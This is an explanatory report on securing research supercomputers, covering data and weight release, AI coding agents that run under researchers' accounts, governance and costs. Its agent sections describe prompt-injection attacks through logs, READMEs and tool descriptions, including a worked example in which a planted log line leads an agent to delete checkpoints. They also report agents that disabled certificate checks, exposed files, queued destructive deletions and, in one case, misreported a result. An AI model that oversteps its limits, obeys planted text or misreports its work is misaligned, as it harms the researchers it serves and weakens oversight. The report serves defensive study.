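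Patient records should normally stay inside. The hospital can release a model trained on them if the model passes a privacy attack test and the hospital accepts that release is permanent. Otherwise the weights should stay inside too, and outsiders can send questions to the model. For the most hazardous pathogen data, the weights should stay inside whatever a privacy test finds, because the danger is what the model can do.

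Institutions that can agree on one closed environment should usually prefer it to federated training. Federated training keeps the data in place, but it sends the latest model to every site in every round, so a thief needs to break into only one site to steal the weights.

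## What changes when an AI agent acts with a researcher's credentials?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to edit a file or submit a job. On a supercomputer, it usually works under the account of the researcher who started it, with all of her permissions. Barriers between users therefore do little to protect her files from the agent.

### What agents do on supercomputers

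Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured agents' use of Harvard's research cluster in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, using logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The 19.5% of observed users who ran coding agents accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of GPU hours. People who adopt agents may be heavy users anyway, so the agents did not necessarily cause all of that work. Agents ran a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people.

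NERSC, the Berkeley centre, lists drafting job scripts and explaining failures from logs among the tasks that suit agents. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) cites a group of agents that built and repaired more than 200 scientific software packages, using compiler errors to decide what to try next.

Systems vary a lot in what they allow an agent to do. The University of Southern California lets researchers run Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, on its clusters. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* explains that the program runs on the cluster under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud. The model proposes a step, and the cluster carries it out and returns the result. These agents may read and edit files and run commands, but they need approval before submitting a job.

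*Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a service in which one agent submits jobs and moves large files across several supercomputers. LARA-HPC, a system on Fugaku, is much stricter. Its agent has no command line and can submit only fixed job templates that have passed a trial run.

### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

To repair a failed job, an agent has to read the job's log. The model receives the log and the researcher's request as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which parts are instructions to follow. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by planting instructions in text the model will read.

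Li calls an agent that has followed such instructions a "hijacked authorized agent". The attacker needs no administrator rights or stolen password, only a way to influence something the agent reads. The login is valid and the account is allowed to take every step, so the centre sees a researcher at work. Li sorts the dangers into five categories:

| Category | How it works |
|---|---|
| Poisoned shared files | Someone leaves text in a result file or README, and an agent reads it days later |
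| Scheduler output and logs | The text appears in output that the agent must read to repair a job |
| Poisoned tools and modules | A tool's description steers the agent before the tool has even run |
| Leakage between projects | An agent working on one project reads another project's data, because its user belongs to both |
| Several agents together | One agent leaves a file, another reads protected data and a third sends it to an outside model |

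Leakage between projects is a harm rather than a means of gaining access, so a single attack can belong to two categories. The list is still useful to a centre because each row describes something the centre could check.

Li defines the problem and proposes a benchmark, TaskBound, to measure it, but reports no attack rates. Each test would pair a task with a written policy and an automatic check of whether the agent broke the policy. Planned tests cover job submission, access to other projects' files and silent changes to scientific parameters. They would also record whether the agent finished its work, since a defence that stops every attack is of little use if it also prevents the agent from doing its task.

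In the Harvard logs, 58.1% of agent users had agents that copied code from a hosting site or installed packages, while 15.6% had agents that searched the web. These figures suggest that planted text is more likely to reach an agent through a README or an installation script than through a search result. Zheng and colleagues measured this exposure but did not count actual injections.

### How often the attacks work

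The best public measurements of indirect prompt injection come from agents that do other work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 were for coding agents. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, its final message also concealed the harmful action. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

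Newer models have since replaced both. The attackers also had advantages that they would rarely have in practice, such as seeing the agent's conversation before they wrote their text. But they could afford to fail often. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%.

A file in a shared directory might easily meet 200 agents.

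Results from July 2026 were better for some models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models when an automatic check reviewed their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar check, 5.83% succeeded. Anthropic benefits from this comparison. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model, so the test does not show how well the newer ones would resist attacks adapted to them.

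Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, had sixteen agents each run a small physics simulation. Four of them also received planted orders, such as one to start a job that would archive the user's home directory. The agents attempted 24 planted launches. A program that checked every launch against written rules refused all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

Metere's company makes that program. The agents used a small model on a single computer, so the test shows that such agents can be misled, but not how often a stronger one would be. The rules also had no effect on the quality of the science. One agent reported a pressure of 2606 when its log recorded 1.395.

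### A permitted deletion that nobody wanted

Suppose a group's storage is nearly full, and a researcher asks her agent to clear out whatever failed runs have left behind.

1. The agent lists the group's directories and reads the logs to find out which runs failed.
2. One log contains a planted line describing a directory of good checkpoints as debris from a crash.
3. The agent issues a command to delete the directory.
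4. The operating system checks whether the researcher may delete it. She may, so 980 GB of checkpoints disappear.
5. The agent reports that it has freed the space.

Her login and her permission to delete were both valid. The computer could not check whether the deletion matched what she meant by "left behind", because she had never told it. Its records will show that she deleted the directory herself.

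Permissions still offer some protection. The command would have failed if the group had kept finished models in storage that only one or two custodians could write to. A model still in training is harder to protect this way, because the training job has to write new checkpoints and normally runs under the same account as the agent.

The same loss can happen without an attacker. On the Harvard cluster, agents issued forced deletions about 101 times per user, compared with 18 for people. Most were probably harmless, since agents also create many temporary files. A command that deletes whatever directory a variable names is more worrying. The variable was empty in 3.5% of the command's uses, the kind of fault that erased 77 TB at Kyoto University.

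Zheng and colleagues saw agents make files accessible to every user on the machine and turn off certificate checks to get past an error. They found 127 exposed API keys, which are passwords for programs, in about three weeks. At Anthropic, an automatic check stopped an agent that had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

### How PegasusAI Studio handles agents

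PegasusAI Studio, the gateway whose login steps appeared at the start, offers several coding agents. Thareja and colleagues wanted the centre to be able to trace everything an agent does to a person, so each agent runs under its user's account and submits jobs with that user's access token. The agent has no rights that the user lacks, and there is no shared agent account for a thief to steal.

This solves the old problem of the community account, but it leaves the agent with all of her rights. The scheduler cannot distinguish the agent's jobs from hers either. Any narrowing has to come from rules about when the agent must ask:

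| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, events and documentation | No approval needed |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data directories | No approval needed |
| Writing elsewhere in her home directory | Always ask |
| Submitting a workflow, which is a linked set of jobs | Always ask, even if she has switched off prompts for routine commands |

The home directory rule is meant to stop an agent from editing its own settings to give itself more freedom. Letting an agent edit data directories is riskier because, as Thareja and colleagues describe the rules, the agent in the clean-up example could apparently delete a checkpoint stored there without asking.

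A filter also scans the model's input for signs of prompt injection and removes access tokens. Studio always records how much each person uses the agents and what happened after each failed run. It keeps conversation text and exact commands only for users who agree. This protects unpublished ideas, but if a user has declined, investigators may be unable to find out what her agent read before it deleted something.

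The evaluation consists of case studies. In the most demanding one, an agent helped repeat the processing behind the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because software containers were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the containers with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then finished, less than an hour after the first failure.

The case shows an agent can make useful repairs under these rules. Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They report no test with planted instructions, so nobody knows how well the filter or the approval rules would stop an attack. They have not let agents submit work unattended and first want evidence that agents can do so reliably.

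### What each defence would have done

| Defence | In the clean-up example | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | The agent's account can read checkpoints but not delete them | Another account and set of permissions to maintain | Damage to files that the agent may change |
| Token limited to one task | It allows deletion only in a temporary directory | Someone has to predict what the task needs | Harm within the task, such as a wrong result |
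| Human approval | The researcher sees the directory's name before it goes | Work stops until she answers | Requests that she approves unread |
| Trial run | The agent lists the files and deletes nothing yet | An extra step for each deletion | A wrong list that looks plausible |

Unlike Studio's designers, the US Energy Department's guidance for research teams, *AI Security and Safety*, recommends giving agents their own limited identities where possible, so that staff can restrict, trace and cancel them separately. With separate identities, Zheng and colleagues would not have had to work out which commands came from agents by checking which program had started which. A centre could also block a hijacked agent without locking out its owner. Each identity must still name a responsible person to keep the accountability that Studio's design provides.

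Task-limited tokens work best for routine jobs, such as copying new checkpoints to a backup each night, because these need the same few rights every time. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why a model has stopped improving cannot say in advance which files the agent will need. The agent will keep stopping if she grants too few rights, but a token that grants too many hardly limits it.

Something other than the model has to enforce the limits on an agent. An instruction never to delete files is only text, and other text planted in what the model reads can lead it to disregard that instruction. At USC CARC, a program checks each command before it runs and blocks destructive ones aimed at another group's data, even where ordinary permissions would allow them. Staff tested it on hundreds of invented commands and more than sixty real scenarios. But users can install their own copy of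 an agent, so CARC does not treat the check as a complete barrier.

Task-specific rules can also reveal a hijacking in progress. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) detected all four types of attack they staged by comparing an agent's actions with limits set for its job. Detection came only after the first forbidden step, which may be too late if that step is a deletion.

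Data export needs particular care because an agent that uses an outside model sends data out all the time. Every file it reads may go to the provider as part of an ordinary request, and requiring approval before uploads will not prevent this. The Department of Energy warns against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out in one workflow. A group with patient records could remove the way to send data out by using a model hosted by the centre and blocking other connections.

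### Approval, and what people do with it

Requiring human approval is the easiest defence to introduce, but it reduces an agent's autonomy the most. On the Harvard cluster, agents took a median of 16 minutes to inspect a job, change something and submit the next one. At that pace, an agent could repeat the cycle about 44 times between eight in the evening and eight in the morning. If its owner must approve each submission, it completes one run and then waits until the owner is awake. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits unattended agents on its supercomputers, which rules out these overnight runs.

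People also stop reading approval requests carefully when there are too many. An agent that issues 3.53 commands a minute produces more than 400 in two hours, too many for anyone to review properly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone proves little, and the company also had a research firm show one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

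Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a researcher might look harder at a command that names her own checkpoints. But neither point easily explains the fall during a session. That fall raises doubts about the policy of centres such as NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, which tells users not to let agents run commands without asking. On this evidence, asking about every command may protect a shared machine less than an automatic check would, although that check still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

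People do read some requests, since users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. A centre can therefore have agents ask rarely, and about larger decisions. NERSC recommends a mode in which the agent can edit files only inside one working directory and has to ask before changing anything outside it. This protects checkpoints kept elsewhere from deletion, but not from theft, because the agent can still read everything its user can.

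For the clean-up task, the agent could delete files it had created but would have to ask before deleting anything else. The request would show a single list with the size, age and owner of each directory. A separate program would compile the list so that a misled agent could not leave anything out. After approval, the system could move the files to a holding area for two weeks before erasing them. The space would not be free until then, so the group would need to start cleaning up before the disk was full.

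## How much security should an open research centre require, and who decides?

The funder, the centre, the gateway's operators, the project leader and the user share responsibility for choosing which safeguards the centre requires, paying for them and keeping them working. Problems often start when one of them assumes that another is taking care of something.

The break-in at RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer may be an example of how security problems become harder to notice when an institute and an outside contractor share the work. RIKEN first blamed a software vulnerability, but has since told a committee of Japan's science ministry that the cause was a combination of settings. Installing updates would not have fixed this. Someone would have had to notice how the settings worked together. Fugaku was still off on 5 December.

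### Who is responsible for what

| Party | Main responsibilities | What can fall through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Conditions of the grant; money for security staff | Gateways that stay online after their grant ends |
| Computing centre | Logins, isolation, system updates and logs | Users' own models and data |
| Gateway operators | The web software; linking each job to a person | Updates to a service that nobody is developing any more |
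| Project leader | Who is a member; how sensitive the data is | Members who have left; data that nobody has classified |
| User | Keys, file permissions, copies of results | Keys to other institutions' machines |

The centre's share of responsibility for protecting users' files is smaller than many users probably assume. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, NIST's draft guidance for supercomputers, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) limit the centre's file integrity checks to system software, so a centre that followed the draft could miss a change to a user's model weights. They also accept that backing up everything may not be feasible, and expect users to copy their results to outside archives promptly.

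One of their reasons is that intermediate results change often and have little value in themselves. This is true of a simulation's temporary files but not of a checkpoint. Project leaders can protect their checkpoints only if they know the centre doesn't. The letter awarding computing time could state which directories the centre backs up and that groups must keep their own checksums.

The widest security gap is probably at gateways that a few people build with a research grant. The grant pays for a working service, and when it ends, the website may stay online and keep its key to the community account. Even large projects struggle with maintenance. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, an American-funded telescope in Chile, reviewed the security of its Science Platform, a gateway for an estimated 7,500 users. Staff upgraded software only when other work gave them a reason to, so a stable service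 could go unpatched for a long time. They also had no set process for learning of new flaws in the platform's internet-facing web server.

A small team has far less time. A developer who can spend a tenth of a 1,700-hour working year on security has 170 hours. NIST's draft lists 288 controls for a supercomputer, which would leave

170 hours ÷ 288 = 35 minutes a year for each.

Many of these controls, such as fire protection, are the centre's job, so it makes little sense to hand a small gateway team the whole list. The centre could run the web server and login for all its small gateways, leaving each team to manage its scientific programs. It could also make a gateway's community account expire when the grant ends unless someone agrees to maintain the gateway.

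### Rules that bind and rules that advise

In the United States, the rules depend largely on who owns the machine and what data is on it. Government-owned supercomputers must follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, a procedure for choosing and checking security controls, and must be authorised and audited to operate. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports many university machines, but its representative, Robert Beverly, told a 2023 workshop (summarised by Guo and colleagues) that it did not seek to impose a particular set of security rules or carry out audits, because it did not want security to impede science.

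White House guidelines from July 2024 also call for research security programmes at universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. These programmes have to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Rules for some kinds of data go further. Since January 2025, the National Institutes of Health has required researchers who use its controlled human genetic data to confirm that their systems meet NIST's standard for sensitive government information. Two groups on the same campus can therefore face very different requirements.

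NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) became final on 4 May. An overlay adapts a general list of controls to one kind of system. This one starts from the middle of three federal security levels and tailors 60 controls to supercomputers. The 2025 draft gives examples of how they differ from ordinary office practice:

| General aim | Adaptation for supercomputers in the draft |
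|---|---|
| Stop users from seeing each other's leftover data | Clear a GPU's memory before the next user gets it |
| Require multi-factor authentication | Ask on entry and when someone changes identity, but not for every connection between nodes |
| Allow only approved programs | Often impractical, because users write their own, so isolate users instead |
| Record security events | Keep the most detail in the management zone, then in the access zone |
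| Log out inactive users | Do not interrupt a running job |

Guo and colleagues add that access to one zone should not automatically give access to another. Outside the US government, the overlay is voluntary, so a university can adopt all, part or none of it unless a funder or contract requires more.

The Genesis Mission, a US programme for AI in science, could extend federal security requirements to more partners. President Trump's order of November 2025, which launched the programme, requires the Department of Energy to run a shared platform under federal cybersecurity standards. The order also calls for strict vetting of outside users and uniform security standards for partners who use the programme's data, models or computers, but it leaves the department to decide what these mean in practice.

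Ian Lee, who also called for more behavioural monitoring, helped write the overlay, so he has a stake in it. SamSearch's *NIST Introduces Cybersecurity Framework for High-Performance Computing* quotes his view that connecting 17 national laboratories and private partners makes the security gap "even more prominent". His concern is still reasonable, because intruders in 2020 moved between centres that were far more loosely connected.

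### Does the EU's duty to protect models reach universities?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for language models is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

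6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

or 63% of the threshold. The same model trained on 24 trillion tokens would just cross it. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities justify it.

The research exemption covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that releases a model for anyone to use, commercially or otherwise, can't rely on it. Apertus falls outside the security duty because of its size, not because universities developed it.

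Most academic models fall outside the duty because they are much smaller, and many also because they never leave research. A small model trained on dangerous pathogen data could still be more hazardous than a large chatbot, but the threshold is based only on the computing used for training. Data protection law applies to a model trained on patient records whatever its size, because it depends on the kind of data used.

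Even for models above the threshold, the commitment to protect the weights under the EU's voluntary code of practice ends when they become public.

### What security costs in speed, effort and money

The 2023 workshop brought together 102 people from government, universities and industry. They discussed which standard controls were hardest to use on supercomputers, and scanning for malicious software was among the worst. The main disk system on Alps holds about 100 petabytes. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, one complete scan would take

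100 million GB ÷ 100 GB per second = 1 million seconds, or nearly 12 days,

and it would compete with users' jobs for the disks throughout. The participants suggested scanning the gateway nodes where files enter, along with the storage that holds system files.

They had similar complaints about recording every file read, which slows a busy parallel file system. Recording access by directory slows the system less, but it would not show which checkpoint someone copied. Updates can kill jobs that have been running for days. A centre can avoid much of this by updating each node when its current job finishes, so users hardly notice.

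These are opinions from discussions, without measurements of any slowdown. The notes list antivirus software among both the most and the least effective measures. They also list multi-factor authentication as effective, but an operator of an NSF-supported machine said it was difficult to arrange for users outside the organisation.

More recently, Yang Guo, who leads NIST's work on supercomputer security, said that efficient encryption and separate zones can improve security without reducing performance, according to GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*. But according to the draft he co-wrote, encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not yet be practical. The two statements are compatible if he meant encryption at the edge of the machine, because encrypting one researcher's connection takes little computing power compared with encrypting every message between thousands of GPUs.

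The best public figures on spending come from Fugaku. It costs about 14 billion yen to run in the 2026 financial year, including about 13 billion for electricity, utilities and other running costs, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. RIKEN said that the total includes cybersecurity and that spending on it is comparatively small, but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the security budget from these numbers, and the remaining billion yen is not that budget.

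The cost of the shutdown is easier to estimate. Between 14 November and 5 December, Fugaku was out of service for 21 days:

14 billion yen × 21 ÷ 365 = 805 million yen.

This is roughly the normal cost of running the machine for that long. Less money was wasted than that because an idle supercomputer uses less electricity, but the figure excludes the cost of building Fugaku and of the investigation. If such a shutdown happened once in ten years, measures that reliably prevented it would be worth about 80 million yen a year, or 0.6% of the operating budget. RIKEN may already spend more than that. The estimate also leaves out what other institutions have to spend because of the stolen keys, which RIKEN has little financial reason to consider because it doesn't come out of its own budget.

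### Keep access open and expect some break-ins

The Rubin Observatory's review assumes that some of the observatory's users will be compromised at any given time. They work at many institutions, on computers that the observatory doesn't manage, so it cannot keep every intruder out. It aims to leave few points to attack, notice intruders, limit the damage they can do and then remove them.

The review treats security as a budget that people pay partly in time. A new check that takes each of 7,500 users two minutes a week would cost

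7,500 × 2 × 52 ÷ 60 = 13,000 hours a year,

the equivalent of more than seven full-time jobs, though no account book would show it. The observatory therefore concentrates on common attacks. Only two of the gaps it lists rank as high risks: slow updates, and a lack of alerts about suspicious activity. It decides against defending the platform from governments and sophisticated criminal groups, and leaves malicious insiders to management and legal measures. If a very capable attacker does come, the review expects the attack to succeed and accepts that risk.

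This position is sensible for astronomical data that few such attackers want, but it is a poor fit for a centre with unpublished medical models. The review also rates data corruption as a low risk, while the operators at the 2023 workshop worried most that an attack might cast doubt on the science.

Cheap AI agents have weakened another part of the argument. The review advises against focusing on attackers who can find unknown flaws, because such people were unlikely to target a telescope. But in September 2026, agents found the flaw in MONAI Label largely on their own. A senior official at Japan's science ministry told Nikkei Asia that threats had grown so quickly in recent months that expanding existing measures was no longer enough.

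A supporter of the Rubin approach could answer that containment works whichever flaw lets the intruder in. For example, the review recommends putting notebooks on their own network, which would restrict an AI agent as well as a person. This is a good answer for damage inside the observatory, but it is less convincing for users' keys to machines at other centres, because one centre cannot accept a risk on another's behalf.

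### Raise the minimum for everyone

On the day RIKEN announced a break-in at its Fugaku supercomputer, Kyoto University's computing organisation decided to introduce multi-factor authentication so that keys stolen from Fugaku could not open Kyoto's own supercomputer. It had to act because it did not already require a second proof of identity from every user. The speed of the decision suggests that the obstacle at Kyoto had been priorities more than technology, though deciding to introduce a control is quicker than getting every user to adopt it.

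Lee's point that staff no longer know all their users also supports a common minimum level of security. NIST presents its overlay as a foundation that many organisations can adopt and adjust.

The main worry about common requirements, reflected in the NSF's approach, is that centres differ so much in their users and research that a rule that suits one may obstruct another. Operators at the workshop added that researchers who find one machine too awkward may move to another, and a centre's funding depends partly on keeping users. A long list of requirements can also lead centres to concentrate on paperwork. Lee himself told the workshop that compliance frameworks help but are not enough, and a centre could meet every requirement on a list without noticing a dangerous combination of settings.

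A minimum standard shared by all centres would partly solve the problem of losing users, because users couldn't avoid a second login step by moving to another centre. The standard could be as short as multi-factor authentication, credentials that expire, prompt updates and a separate management network. These four measures would suit almost any centre, and none requires staff to judge anyone's research. A funder would probably achieve more by requiring and paying for them than by giving a small team 288 controls to implement without funding.

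### Protect each asset according to its value and hazard

The remaining approach is to apply strict measures only where theft, loss or misuse would do serious harm. Bloomfield and colleagues' levels for pathogen data and RAND's for model weights both follow this principle. Supporters argue that treating everything as dangerous would slow a lot of harmless research for very little benefit.

Their argument has a weakness on a shared machine, where an intruder can enter through a project that nobody thought worth protecting. Once the intruder has an administrator's key, a file's label does not stop them from reading it. Fugaku served both universities and companies, and Xinhua cites Nikkei Asia's warning that a leak of their advanced research would seriously damage Japan's industrial competitiveness.

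Because intruders had compromised several RIKEN servers, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, wanted investigators to check whether RIKEN had properly isolated its important internal systems from those open to the internet and whether its access controls were adequate. He also said research institutions have to balance convenience and security. Cutting off outside connections would make Fugaku safer, but it exists in large part to serve outside researchers.

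Labels can therefore supplement a common minimum but not replace it, and the most sensitive projects need a separate area with its own logins and storage. The labels can be simple. Besides publication plans, the application for computing time could ask whether the project uses personal data, whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, and how much the model would cost to retrain. The last answer has to be updated during the project, because checkpoints become more valuable as training goes on.

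Project leaders know their data best, but they have a reason to choose a low label because a higher one means more work. A workable compromise would let the leader propose the label and the centre raise it, with a quick appeal to someone independent of both. The funder would set the minimum for every centre. It is the only one of the five parties that pays for many centres, so it has a reason to care when a key stolen from one opens another.
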